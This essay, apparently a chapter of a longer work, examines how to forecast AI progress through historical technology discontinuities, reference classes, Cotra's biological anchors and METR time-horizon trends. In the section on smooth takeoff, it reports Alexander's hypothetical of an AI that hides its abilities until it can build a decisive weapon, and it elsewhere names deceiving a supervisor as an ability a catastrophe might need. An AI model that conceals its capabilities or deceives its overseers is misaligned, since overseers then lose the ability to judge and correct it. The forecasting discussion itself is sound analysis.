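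The number of trends appears to be 38, though *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives 37 in one place and 38 in others. Older summaries mention only 68 discontinuities, probably because the researchers were still adding cases.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity and 12, or 32%, had a large, robust one. An average trend had about a one in a thousand chance of a large, robust discontinuity in any given year, but these discontinuities accounted for about 14% of its progress.

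### Bombs, superconductors and telegraph cables

Engineers often rate an explosive by its power relative to the same weight of TNT. On that scale, the best explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500. The earlier growth averaged about 0.14% a year. At that rate, getting from 2 to 4,500 would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* used more exact figures and got about 7,000 years, or at least 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

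In 1946, nuclear bombs didn't clearly provide more explosive energy per dollar than TNT, though. In 2014 dollars, making one more bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, and the average was $111,000 once development costs were included. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts also had too few prices to measure a trend in cost.

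Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that when Eliezer Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear technology, he has in mind a single pile of uranium, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. That process resembles the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, but the history of explosives is not evidence about that loop.

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. The first one, discovered in 1911, had to be within 4.2 degrees of absolute zero. The record then rose by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists thought theory ruled out anything much above 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1986 a ceramic reached 35. The next year another reached 93, a gain of 58 degrees. At the old rate that gain would have taken about 141 years, so the record was about 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

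According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* (2020), the record afterwards rose by 5.7 degrees a year. At that rate, a gain of 58 degrees would have equalled only about ten years of progress. The size of the discontinuity therefore depends on when one decides that a new trend has begun, and AI Impacts generally waited for the third data point.

Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross the Atlantic by ship. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* records that the first cable lasted six weeks and took over sixteen hours to transmit a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria. Grace calculates that a ship would have been faster for any message over about 1,400 words, so the 2,085-year discontinuity depends on the researchers' choice to time a 140-character message. After the cable failed, messages went by ship again for eight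 years.

### The same jump on slow and fast trends

For an exponential trend, the number of years of earlier progress in a jump is:

years = log(size of the jump) ÷ log(1 + yearly growth rate)

On a trend that grows by 2% a year, a jump to ten times the old value equals about 116 years of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.02). On a trend that grows by 30% a year, it equals about 9 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.3). AI Impacts would have called the tenfold jump a large discontinuity in the slow trend and left it out of the count in the fast one.

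| Yearly growth | Worth of a tenfold jump | Jump needed for 10 years | Jump needed for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 116 years | 1.2-fold | 7-fold |
| 30% | 9 years | 14-fold | 250 billion-fold |
| 100% | 3.3 years | 1,024-fold | About 10³⁰-fold |

Many trends in AI are at least as steep as the bottom row, so AI could hardly produce a large discontinuity by this definition. In a discussion of the AI Impacts results, one commenter imagined that the United States was secretly running a trillion-dollar AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. But computing power for the largest AI systems had been growing more than tenfold a year, so this ten-thousand-fold jump in spending would have equaled slightly less than four years of growth and would not have counted as even a moderate discontinuity.

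AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either. The ratings of chess programs rose so evenly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image recognition contest persuaded many researchers to take up the method, was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the method measures how early a change came and reveals little about how large it was or how long people had to respond. If an ability doubles every year, it grows sixteenfold in four years without any discontinuity. People watching the trend could see this coming, which is an advantage over an unexpected invention, but anyone who needed ten years to write laws or test safeguards would still be too late.

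### Sempere's fifty technologies

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities where people already suspected them, so its 32% is at best an upper limit on how common they are. To get a fairer sample, the forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, because its editors had most likely not been thinking about discontinuities when they compiled it. He read about each one, mainly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever made a sudden jump.

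Sempere decided that 19 of the 50 technologies in his sample had made a sudden jump, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24% of the sample. The big jumps included those in aviation, printing, radar and the production of aluminium. Ceramics, condoms and roller coasters were among the technologies that had probably improved without a sudden jump.

He guessed that about a third of the 12 technologies he thought had probably made big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would leave four technologies out of 50, or 8%. AI Impacts had already investigated seven of the 12 and found large, robust discontinuities in three, which provides a small check on his guess. If the same share held for all 12, about five would pass, or 10% of the sample.

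When a technology jumped, the jump came on average 88 years after the technology began, or after 1750 if the technology was older. This suggests a chance of about 1% a year for a technology that is going to jump. Sempere multiplied this by a 10% chance that a technology jumps at all, and got 0.1% a year. AI Impacts has the same figure, but the match is partly luck, because its average includes trends that go back thousands of years.

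Sempere's sample has biases of its own. He warned that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many, and suggested pooling several people's judgements. Wikipedia's editors may also favour technologies with memorable histories. But AI Impacts could include only technologies with usable figures, and Sempere was surprised that printing hadn't qualified.

For AI, Sempere raised his estimate to a 30% chance of a large, robust discontinuity at some point, with a 2% chance each year if AI is the kind of technology that has one. He admitted that he had no principled method for this. A critic replied that the arguments about AI concern a jump at one particular time, when AI reaches roughly human ability, and that a jump at some point in a field's whole history is much more likely. Sempere's figures imply about a 3% chance of a discontinuity in a given five-year period.

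### How much depends on the metric

Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts measured a jump equal to around 400 years of progress at the previous rate in both weight and cargo capacity. But the ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors, and *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent investigation by Sempere, puts the jump in length at about 40 years.

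The size of a jump depends as much on the shape of the earlier trend as on the choice of metric. British warships had been growing along a hyperbola that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Some economists have fitted similar curves to world output. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that warship trend. The ship lost money for years, and Grace thinks about forty years passed before anyone built a larger one.

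The size of a discontinuity is a poor guide to how much an invention mattered. The printing press caused no robust discontinuity in the number or price of books, although the time it took for book production to double fell from 104 years to 43. Penicillin didn't cause one in American deaths from syphilis, because doctors already had a fairly effective drug. The Paris Gun did cause a large discontinuity, by shooting shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile. But the German army used it mainly to frighten Parisians, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

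A technology can also have abrupt effects when the metric used to track it changes smoothly. One commenter on Sempere's work asked whether progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs. European shipbuilders had improved their designs over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the results all at once. Similarly, the atomic bomb made it possible for a single aeroplane to destroy a city in 1945, even if the cost of explosive energy changed little.

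Others complained that anyone who tries enough metrics will find a smooth one, so the claim that progress is continuous can never be proved wrong. This objection is fair when the metric is chosen afterwards, but not when a forecaster names it in advance, because the forecast can then turn out to be wrong. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* recommends looking for metrics that change smoothly because they are the easiest to forecast.

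AI Impacts also left out metrics that start from zero. When the first scooter of a certain brand is made, the number of those scooters goes from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by the project's method. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that this omission does little harm, because a new invention that matters should also cause a discontinuity in some older, broader metric, such as how cheaply people can travel. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.)

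Aviation shows that this can take a while. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners a few years later, but it couldn't cross an ocean. Aeroplanes gained speed and range year by year without affecting the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing. In 1919 one had enough range to cross, and it did so at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace suggests that ballistic missiles followed the same pattern, because a missile that is too slow falls into the sea. People could have predicted that jump by following the progress of rockets, but not by watching only the Atlantic record.

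### Why the most valued metrics seldom jump

People who expect gradual progress argue that the metrics that matter most should improve smoothly. AI Impacts gives the hypothetical example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the better gun would cost so much more. People also look hard for small improvements to the metrics they care about, and usually find plenty.

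The data fit this explanation. Sixteen of the 38 metrics described features of products that weren't their main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six metrics came close to measuring what a product was for, and they had two discontinuities in total, neither large. The three metrics closest to overall value had none. But there were only three, and Grace notes that they were especially hard to measure, so the researchers may have missed discontinuities in them.

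Some of the ten large events are also exceptions. Physicists had been trying to make warmer superconductors for decades, and businessmen wanted a telegraph to America badly enough to make five attempts to lay a cable. Effort smooths progress only if people know the thing is possible and can find small steps that work. A cable that reaches nine tenths of the way across an ocean is useless. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible (though Leo Szilard did), so nobody had spent decades gradually improving them.

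AI companies work hard on the abilities they can sell, such as writing software, so progress in these should be comparatively smooth. Like Paul Christiano's argument about human evolution, this argument is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to improve. These probably include several that a catastrophe would require, such as deceiving a supervisor.

### What AI Impacts concluded about AI

AI Impacts found no convincing reason to put the chance of a large discontinuity in AI above "the extremely low base rate for all technologies". It called the question open because many people who had thought about it disagreed. It had then verified only about five discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate.

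The researchers considered about ten reasons why AI might be special. One is that a company could run thousands of copies of a human-level AI as soon as it had built the first. They replied that this is true of all software. A new music player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse. Copying would therefore make an existing jump bigger but wouldn't cause one by itself.

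Another reason is that AI has uneven skills. By the time a machine can do the hardest part of a job as well as a person, it may be far better at everything else, so replacing the person would cause a sudden gain. The researchers gave the same answer as Richard Ngo, that people can use a machine for part of a job, but they conceded that this doesn't work for every skill. If a computer thinks very fast but can't drive safely, a human driver can't use its speed.

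Their answer on the intelligence explosion is weaker. They acknowledged that an explosion wouldn't strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only slightly faster than the last, though it could look like one from outside. They objected that feedback loops are common and rarely go far enough to dominate anything. That justifies asking for evidence about this particular loop, but counting single jumps can't provide that evidence.

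The project's figures on changes in the rate of progress are more relevant. The rate changed sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace inferred that after one sudden jump, people should expect further fast progress. She called this a quick observation that somebody ought to check.

By April 2020, when the count was complete, she had also concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". Calling the chance of one "extremely low" is therefore an overstatement. One in a thousand is low for any single year, but if that chance stayed constant, a trend would have about a 10% chance of a large, robust discontinuity in a century.

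Later work has added to this view without overturning it. In January 2023, AI Impacts added a note to its *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) saying that the page contained uncorrected errors, but that they probably didn't affect its finding of smooth progress. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, Korzekwa (2022) found that the first version of a breakthrough technology is usually almost useless. For example, the first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a good sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin couldn't make enough to save its first patient.

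Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. Materials were so scarce and the war so urgent that the Manhattan Project had to solve the practical problems before it tested anything. Korzekwa thinks the first version of an important AI capability could likewise be dangerous immediately if a government or someone else spent billions on it. AI companies now spend that much.

He put the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at about 50%. He also accepted a reader's objection that his examples came largely from the search for discontinuities, and that AI might develop more like computers or mobile phones, which never had an obvious breakthrough. If AI does follow his patterns, people will probably see a weak version of a dangerous ability before a strong one, but they may not have long to prepare. For example, the brightest artificial light took about ten years to double in intensity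 between 1800 and 1945, but after the invention of the laser in 1960, it doubled every six months for more than fifteen years.

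## Which extrapolation counts as normal

AI Impacts had to choose which past trend to extend before it could measure how far progress had jumped, and people disagree about which trend to extend for AI. If world output keeps doubling every 19 years, the economy of 2045 will be about twice the size of today's. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every few months, AI will be able to do a year-long project in 2028. Both forecasts continue a pattern in past data, but each side finds the other's forecast strange.

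Forecasters hold different things constant when they extrapolate. Some assume that societies will absorb new technology at their usual pace. Others assume that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. Still others hold the underlying causes constant, so they expect the trend to change when a new cause appears.

### Outside and inside views

Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists behind the Linda experiment, once helped to write a school textbook on decision-making. The team members privately guessed how long it would take, and their guesses ranged from eighteen months to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar groups had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years, as did Kahneman's team, which finished in eight.

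The guesses came from an inside view, a forecast based on a model of how the particular case works. The expert's figures provided an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases. That record reflected illnesses, divorces and trouble with officials, which nobody had included in the plan.

Robin Hanson took an outside view when he forecast the next growth mode from earlier ones. In their 2008 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that this method can predict when a textbook will be finished because the same things delay most textbooks. When something new changes the underlying causes, he argued, people using the outside view end up arguing about which past cases are similar. He also distrusted detailed inside views, since nobody can model the future closely enough to put dates on it. He recommended a "weak inside view", which means thinking through the causes at work and drawing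 only loose conclusions, and only when the reasons strongly favor one side. For example, he claimed that much faster minds would design better chips sooner, but didn't say how much sooner.

A weak inside view avoids precise numbers, but its conclusions can be as drastic as those of any other view. It is also hard to check, because almost any outcome would fit a prediction like "sooner". If Yudkowsky had named a doubling time for chips, events could have proved him wrong.

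In a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo objected to how the other side used the term "outside view". It originally meant looking up how often something happened in similar cases, but people had stretched it to cover extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, correcting for a known bias and distrusting anything that sounds weird. Research on forecasting supports the original method in some settings, and Kokotajlo thought people were using the term to give the other methods the same credibility. He asked them to name the method they were using.

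Someone who says that "the outside view" counts against forecasts of AI catastrophe may mean that earlier prophecies of doom failed, that most experts give catastrophe a low probability, or that the idea sounds absurd. A defender of these forecasts would need a different answer to each objection.

### Competing reference classes

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander describes a game called "reference class tennis". One player says AI will be slow because it is an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will be fast because it is an invention like the nuclear bomb. In Alexander's parody, the players continue until one compares AI to a turtle, because a computer case resembles a shell, and the other compares it to a tiger, because both are dangerous.

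Alexander thinks that Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both tried to avoid this game in 2021 but didn't quite manage it. Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons included Bitcoin, nuclear weapons and AlphaGo, the program that suddenly overtook all earlier Go programs. Christiano preferred chess programs, computers, ships and world output. Neither list is a fair sample, and ships are an awkward choice for Christiano, who argues for gradual progress, because the *Great Eastern* was far larger than any ship before it.

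A person who can't decide between two reference classes can use both. Suppose she gives 90% weight to a class in which catastrophe follows 1% of the time, and 10% weight to one in which it follows 50% of the time. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%. If she then learned that the first base rate was really 0.1%, her estimate would fall only to about 5.1%. Most of her estimate comes from the class she thinks is probably wrong, so whether that class deserves 10% or 1% weight matters far more than a more precise base rate for the other.

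Kahneman's expert had a good reference class because it contained many teams doing the same kind of work, and he had not picked them to win an argument. No class for superintelligence comes close to meeting those conditions. Even people who say they are only using the outside view therefore have to argue about causes at some point.

### Steady social and economic change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for ordinary change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people and institutions will control how fast AI changes the world. They still consider AI important, and compare it with electricity and the internet.

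Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages that each take time. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. The last stage can take decades. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. Productivity rose strongly only about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned whole factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings, and they think people can limit how much power they give to a capable AI.

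Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have clarified their view of AI as a normal technology more than they have changed it. In a guide published in September 2025, they wrote that a normal technology need not be mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

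They now disagree mainly about whether such a system is near. Kapoor still doubts that measured progress means as much as people think. In November 2026 he said he was not surprised that the newest models fell short on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The history of electricity is good evidence about how soon hospitals and law firms will reorganise, but weaker evidence about AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish training it, without a regulator's permission or a new building. If the danger comes from inside those companies, slow adoption elsewhere does little to prevent it, and may leave the rest of society with little experience of the technology when trouble starts.

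### Smooth but steep

Christiano also expects continuity, but he extrapolates the trend in AI and expects the economy to follow it. He reasons that if somebody can build something impressive this year, they or someone else could probably have built a slightly worse version last year, which would already have been useful. So he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

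A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, faster than the world economy has ever grown. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would therefore look like an upheaval to almost everyone living through it. Alexander adds that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

David Roodman's accelerating curve would pass the test. After a doubling that takes six years, the next ones take about 4, 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 years. People would have about six years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the first one that takes less than a year. An economy that grew at 3% a year and then doubled within twelve months would fail the test, because it would have grown only 13% in the four years before.

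A takeoff lasting six years would let governments see what was happening and let engineers test systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. With a sudden takeoff, engineers would need safety methods ready beforehand. The disagreement about curves is therefore partly about which work to do now. A gradual takeoff also involves many companies and countries, so more people can influence it but nobody controls it.

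Yudkowsky had two practical objections to using output as the test. Regulators can keep a technology off the market for years after it works, and he said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person could buy a self-driving car. An AI might also hide its abilities. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ starts at 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a decisive weapon. It would have to behave for only a year, during which the economic figures would look disappointing.

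### When the cause changes

Yudkowsky's deeper objection, which he had earlier made to Hanson, is that a trend such as Moore's law depends on the minds that sustain it. Transistor density doubled about every eighteen months. If minds a million times faster did the same work and nothing else slowed them, it would double every 47 seconds. Nobody expects that rate, because factories and experiments would slow such minds down. But to keep forecasting a doubling every eighteen months would be to assume that their extra speed made no difference.

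Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, so the new cause would arrive gradually and people would see the curve start to bend. Yudkowsky thought that people find smooth curves mostly in hindsight, after they know which quantity to plot.

Recent events fit Christiano's mechanism better than his test. AI now does part of AI research, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, so there has been a period of mediocre self-improvement. But world output is nowhere near doubling in four years, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a "naive extrapolation" reaches superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks full automation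 of AI research now looks closer, but that an explosion is far from inevitable because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later.

A new cause can be hard to tell from a delayed old one. METR also examined a recent jump in how well OpenAI's models predict text. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this part of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the company was catching up, and anyone who extrapolates from the jump will overshoot. If AI had done the research, the jump might be the start of even faster progress. A forecaster can't tell which from the curve alone and has to find out what the researchers did.

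### Doubts about long-range prediction

Fisher and Severini question whether any of these curves supports a forecast decades ahead. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI as capable as people to remake society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They think the two camps disagree less about the technology than about three questions that engineers can't settle by measurement: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes over the long run.

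Ray Kurzweil's theory shows how heavily a forecast can depend on the third assumption. He accepts that any single technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he holds that a new technology always takes over, so progress as a whole stays exponential. Evidence that chips are reaching a physical limit therefore doesn't count against the theory, because Kurzweil expects something else to replace chips. He treats the overall pattern as a law, but there is much less evidence for such a law than for any one of the curves.

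Fisher and Severini are more comfortable with people who call the transformation likely rather than inevitable. They cite Nick Bostrom, who said it would require present trends to continue and superintelligence to be technically possible. He thought both conditions were probably true but neither was certain. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, who has said that optimists and pessimists differ largely in temperament, and that he is himself "mildly depressed".

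Their argument is strongest against people who claim to know that a transformation must come by a certain decade, and weaker against someone who gives it a 20% chance. A sceptic who is confident that nothing of the kind will happen before 2060 is also making a long-range prediction. A pension fund that assumes 2% growth until then relies on a trend whose causes may change.

### Biological anchors

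Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate attempt to turn trends into a date. In a draft report of 2020 she asked when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used biology to guess how much computation that would take, in five steps:

1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
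2. Allow for AI using computation less efficiently than a brain does.
3. Use several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate the computation needed to train such an AI.
4. Extend the trends in chip prices, algorithms and spending to find when someone could pay for it.
5. Give each anchor a weight and combine the results into a probability for every year.

The anchors span a factor of about 10¹⁷. A person in her early thirties has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, her brain has done about 10²⁴ operations. Cotra gave this "lifetime" anchor a weight of only 5%. At the other end, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had done about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave that anchor 10%, and another 10% to one based on the size of the human genome.

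Three estimates for an artificial neural network about as powerful as a brain received 65% of the weight. They differed in how long the AI must work before it learns whether it has done well, from seconds to years. For the same amount of computation, a network that gets feedback every second can learn from far more examples than one that must first finish a month's work. The combined forecast had a median of about 2050.

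Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use power so differently. He thought the same was true of computation, because the amount an AI needs depends on its algorithm, and the important algorithms did not exist yet. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison in 1988 and predicted AI for about 2010. He also distrusted the new forecast's date because people tend to predict that AI is thirty years away. Yudkowsky refused to name a year himself, though he admitted that his behaviour implied a median well before 2050.

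The objection is strong against the anchors as measurements of the computation needed, but weaker against them as upper limits. If a brain can learn to do science using 10²⁴ operations, then some method using that many operations exists. A forecaster therefore learns something when companies pass that level, though she still can't tell when anyone will find the method.

In a later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026), Alexander calls the report the landmark forecast of the early 2020s. He credits it with predicting that larger training runs would produce much better AI and that a boom would follow. By 2026, though, the report's forecast date looked too late. Cotra had moved her own median to 2040 as early as 2022.

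Cotra's least accurate input was probably the speed at which algorithms improve. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it halves about every eight months. Over ten years, halving every two and a half years cuts the computation needed by a factor of 16, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 33,000.

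This difference has less effect on the total because two other trends also contribute. Cotra expected chips to halve in price about every two and a half years and spending to double about every two. Combined with her figure for algorithms, these trends give 1.3 doublings of useful computation a year. The faster figure raises that to 2.4, so progress that would have taken 18 years takes ten. A forecaster who accepted all her anchors could therefore have reached a much earlier date by changing only the figure for algorithms.

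The programmer David Schneider-Joseph found another weak input. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, Cotra estimated that AI methods were roughly 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph observed that most of these comparisons had nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. An estimate of how efficient current algorithms are should change as the algorithms improve. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

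Critics of the retrospective thought it too kind. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor came from nematodes (tiny worms), and one critic took this as a sign that the whole process was detached from reality. Alexander's defence was that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them hardly changes the result. The critic answered that someone who produces absurd extremes deserves less trust about the middle. He also argued that Yudkowsky had foreseen the real problem, which was that the report had not allowed for changes of method like the one companies later found, improving models by letting them compute for longer on each answer. Another reader replied that longer computation soon costs more than hiring people and doesn't change the long-run picture much.

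Both sides are partly right, but the critic gives Yudkowsky a little too much credit. Yudkowsky correctly said that the method in Cotra's report was unreliable and that its date was probably too late. But a forecast of only "before 2050" is much easier to get right than a probability for every year. Cotra's report also had the advantage that other people could find the faulty number and replace it.

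### Extending METR's time horizons

Forecasters now rely more on direct measurements of AI. METR gives models software tasks that skilled people have also done, and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

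From 2019 to early 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, and METR found that an exponential fitted this growth far better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. Progress then sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with about 210 historically. By early 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* put it at about three and a half months. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because companies had recently multiplied the amount of trial-and-error training and could not keep multiplying it.

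METR's latest figures, published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), showed no slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the horizon at the end of the year had been 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be no more than about 40. Continuing the old trend would have given a forecast of less than 20 hours.

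Suppose a forecaster started from 16 hours in March 2026, the most METR's tasks could then measure reliably, and assumed a doubling every four months. Reaching a 2,000-hour task, about a working year, would require a 125-fold increase, which takes almost seven doublings, or about 28 months.

Now suppose that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4 months, the next 3.6, then 3.24, and so on. If the first doubling takes *d* months, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

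months = 10 × *d* × (1 − 0.9^*n*)

If *d* is 4, the 2,000-hour task is about 21 months away. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months and the curve becomes infinite in July 2029.

If both curves start again from 40 hours in November 2026, with a first doubling of 3.6 months, the steady curve reaches the 2,000-hour task after about 20 months and the accelerating one after about 16. The accelerating curve becomes infinite after 36 months.

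| Months after November 2026 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 6 | 127 hours | 133 hours |
| 12 | 400 hours | 580 hours |
| 18 | 1,300 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 24 | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours |

An infinite time horizon is less absurd than infinite economic output. People have no obvious limit on how long a project they can complete, because they can plan, take notes and correct mistakes for as long as they need to. An AI that could do the same might have no task length at which its success rate fell to half. That is one reason to expect the horizon's doublings to get quicker, although we can't tell from it when they will.

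### Why the two curves are hard to tell apart

After six months, the two curves in the table differ by less than 5%, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom.

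Processing the results adds further error. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake and cut its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The times for the November tasks are also mostly estimates. If people estimate that a task takes 80 hours when it takes 40, the measured horizon doubles without any change in the AI.

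A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The scale may account for some of the speed-up as models crossed the 2-to-30-minute range, but it can't explain why the fast pace continued beyond that range.

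People can easily read too much into one result with data like these. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 25 minutes at an 80% success rate, and a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) took this as strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which predicted four hours by the end of the year. The result was fair evidence against that curve, but a curve that accelerated more gently would have looked like an ordinary exponential at that point. Eight months later, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because newer models had kept to the faster trend (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*).

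The same forecasters have since looked for something better to extrapolate. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wanted to predict when a leading company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI for coding. They admit that nobody knows what time horizon this requires, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that people disagree strongly about how much the time horizon trend should accelerate.

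They now prefer to extend coding uplift, which is how much faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled their speed in August 2026, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that the milestone needed a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the milestone would arrive in May 2028.

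A definable end point is an improvement, but the starting figure is uncertain. Kokotajlo's estimate of a twofold speed-up is a compromise between a METR experiment that found a speed-up of as little as 4% and a survey of Anthropic staff whose answers averaged fourfold. The forecasters found it encouraging that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave similar dates, but the same three people chose the inputs for all three. In November, after METR's study of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved their forecast for an AI that could replace the best human researchers to 2027.

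### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions and mostly have answers that a computer can check. The people whose times serve as the human baseline are skilled but new to the task, and an employee who knows the project would often be much quicker. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of work, so a horizon of a week in software doesn't imply the same horizon in management or biology.

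In its November update, METR also gave models tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The best recent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". There are too few such tasks to establish a trend, even though choosing what to work on is a large part of research.

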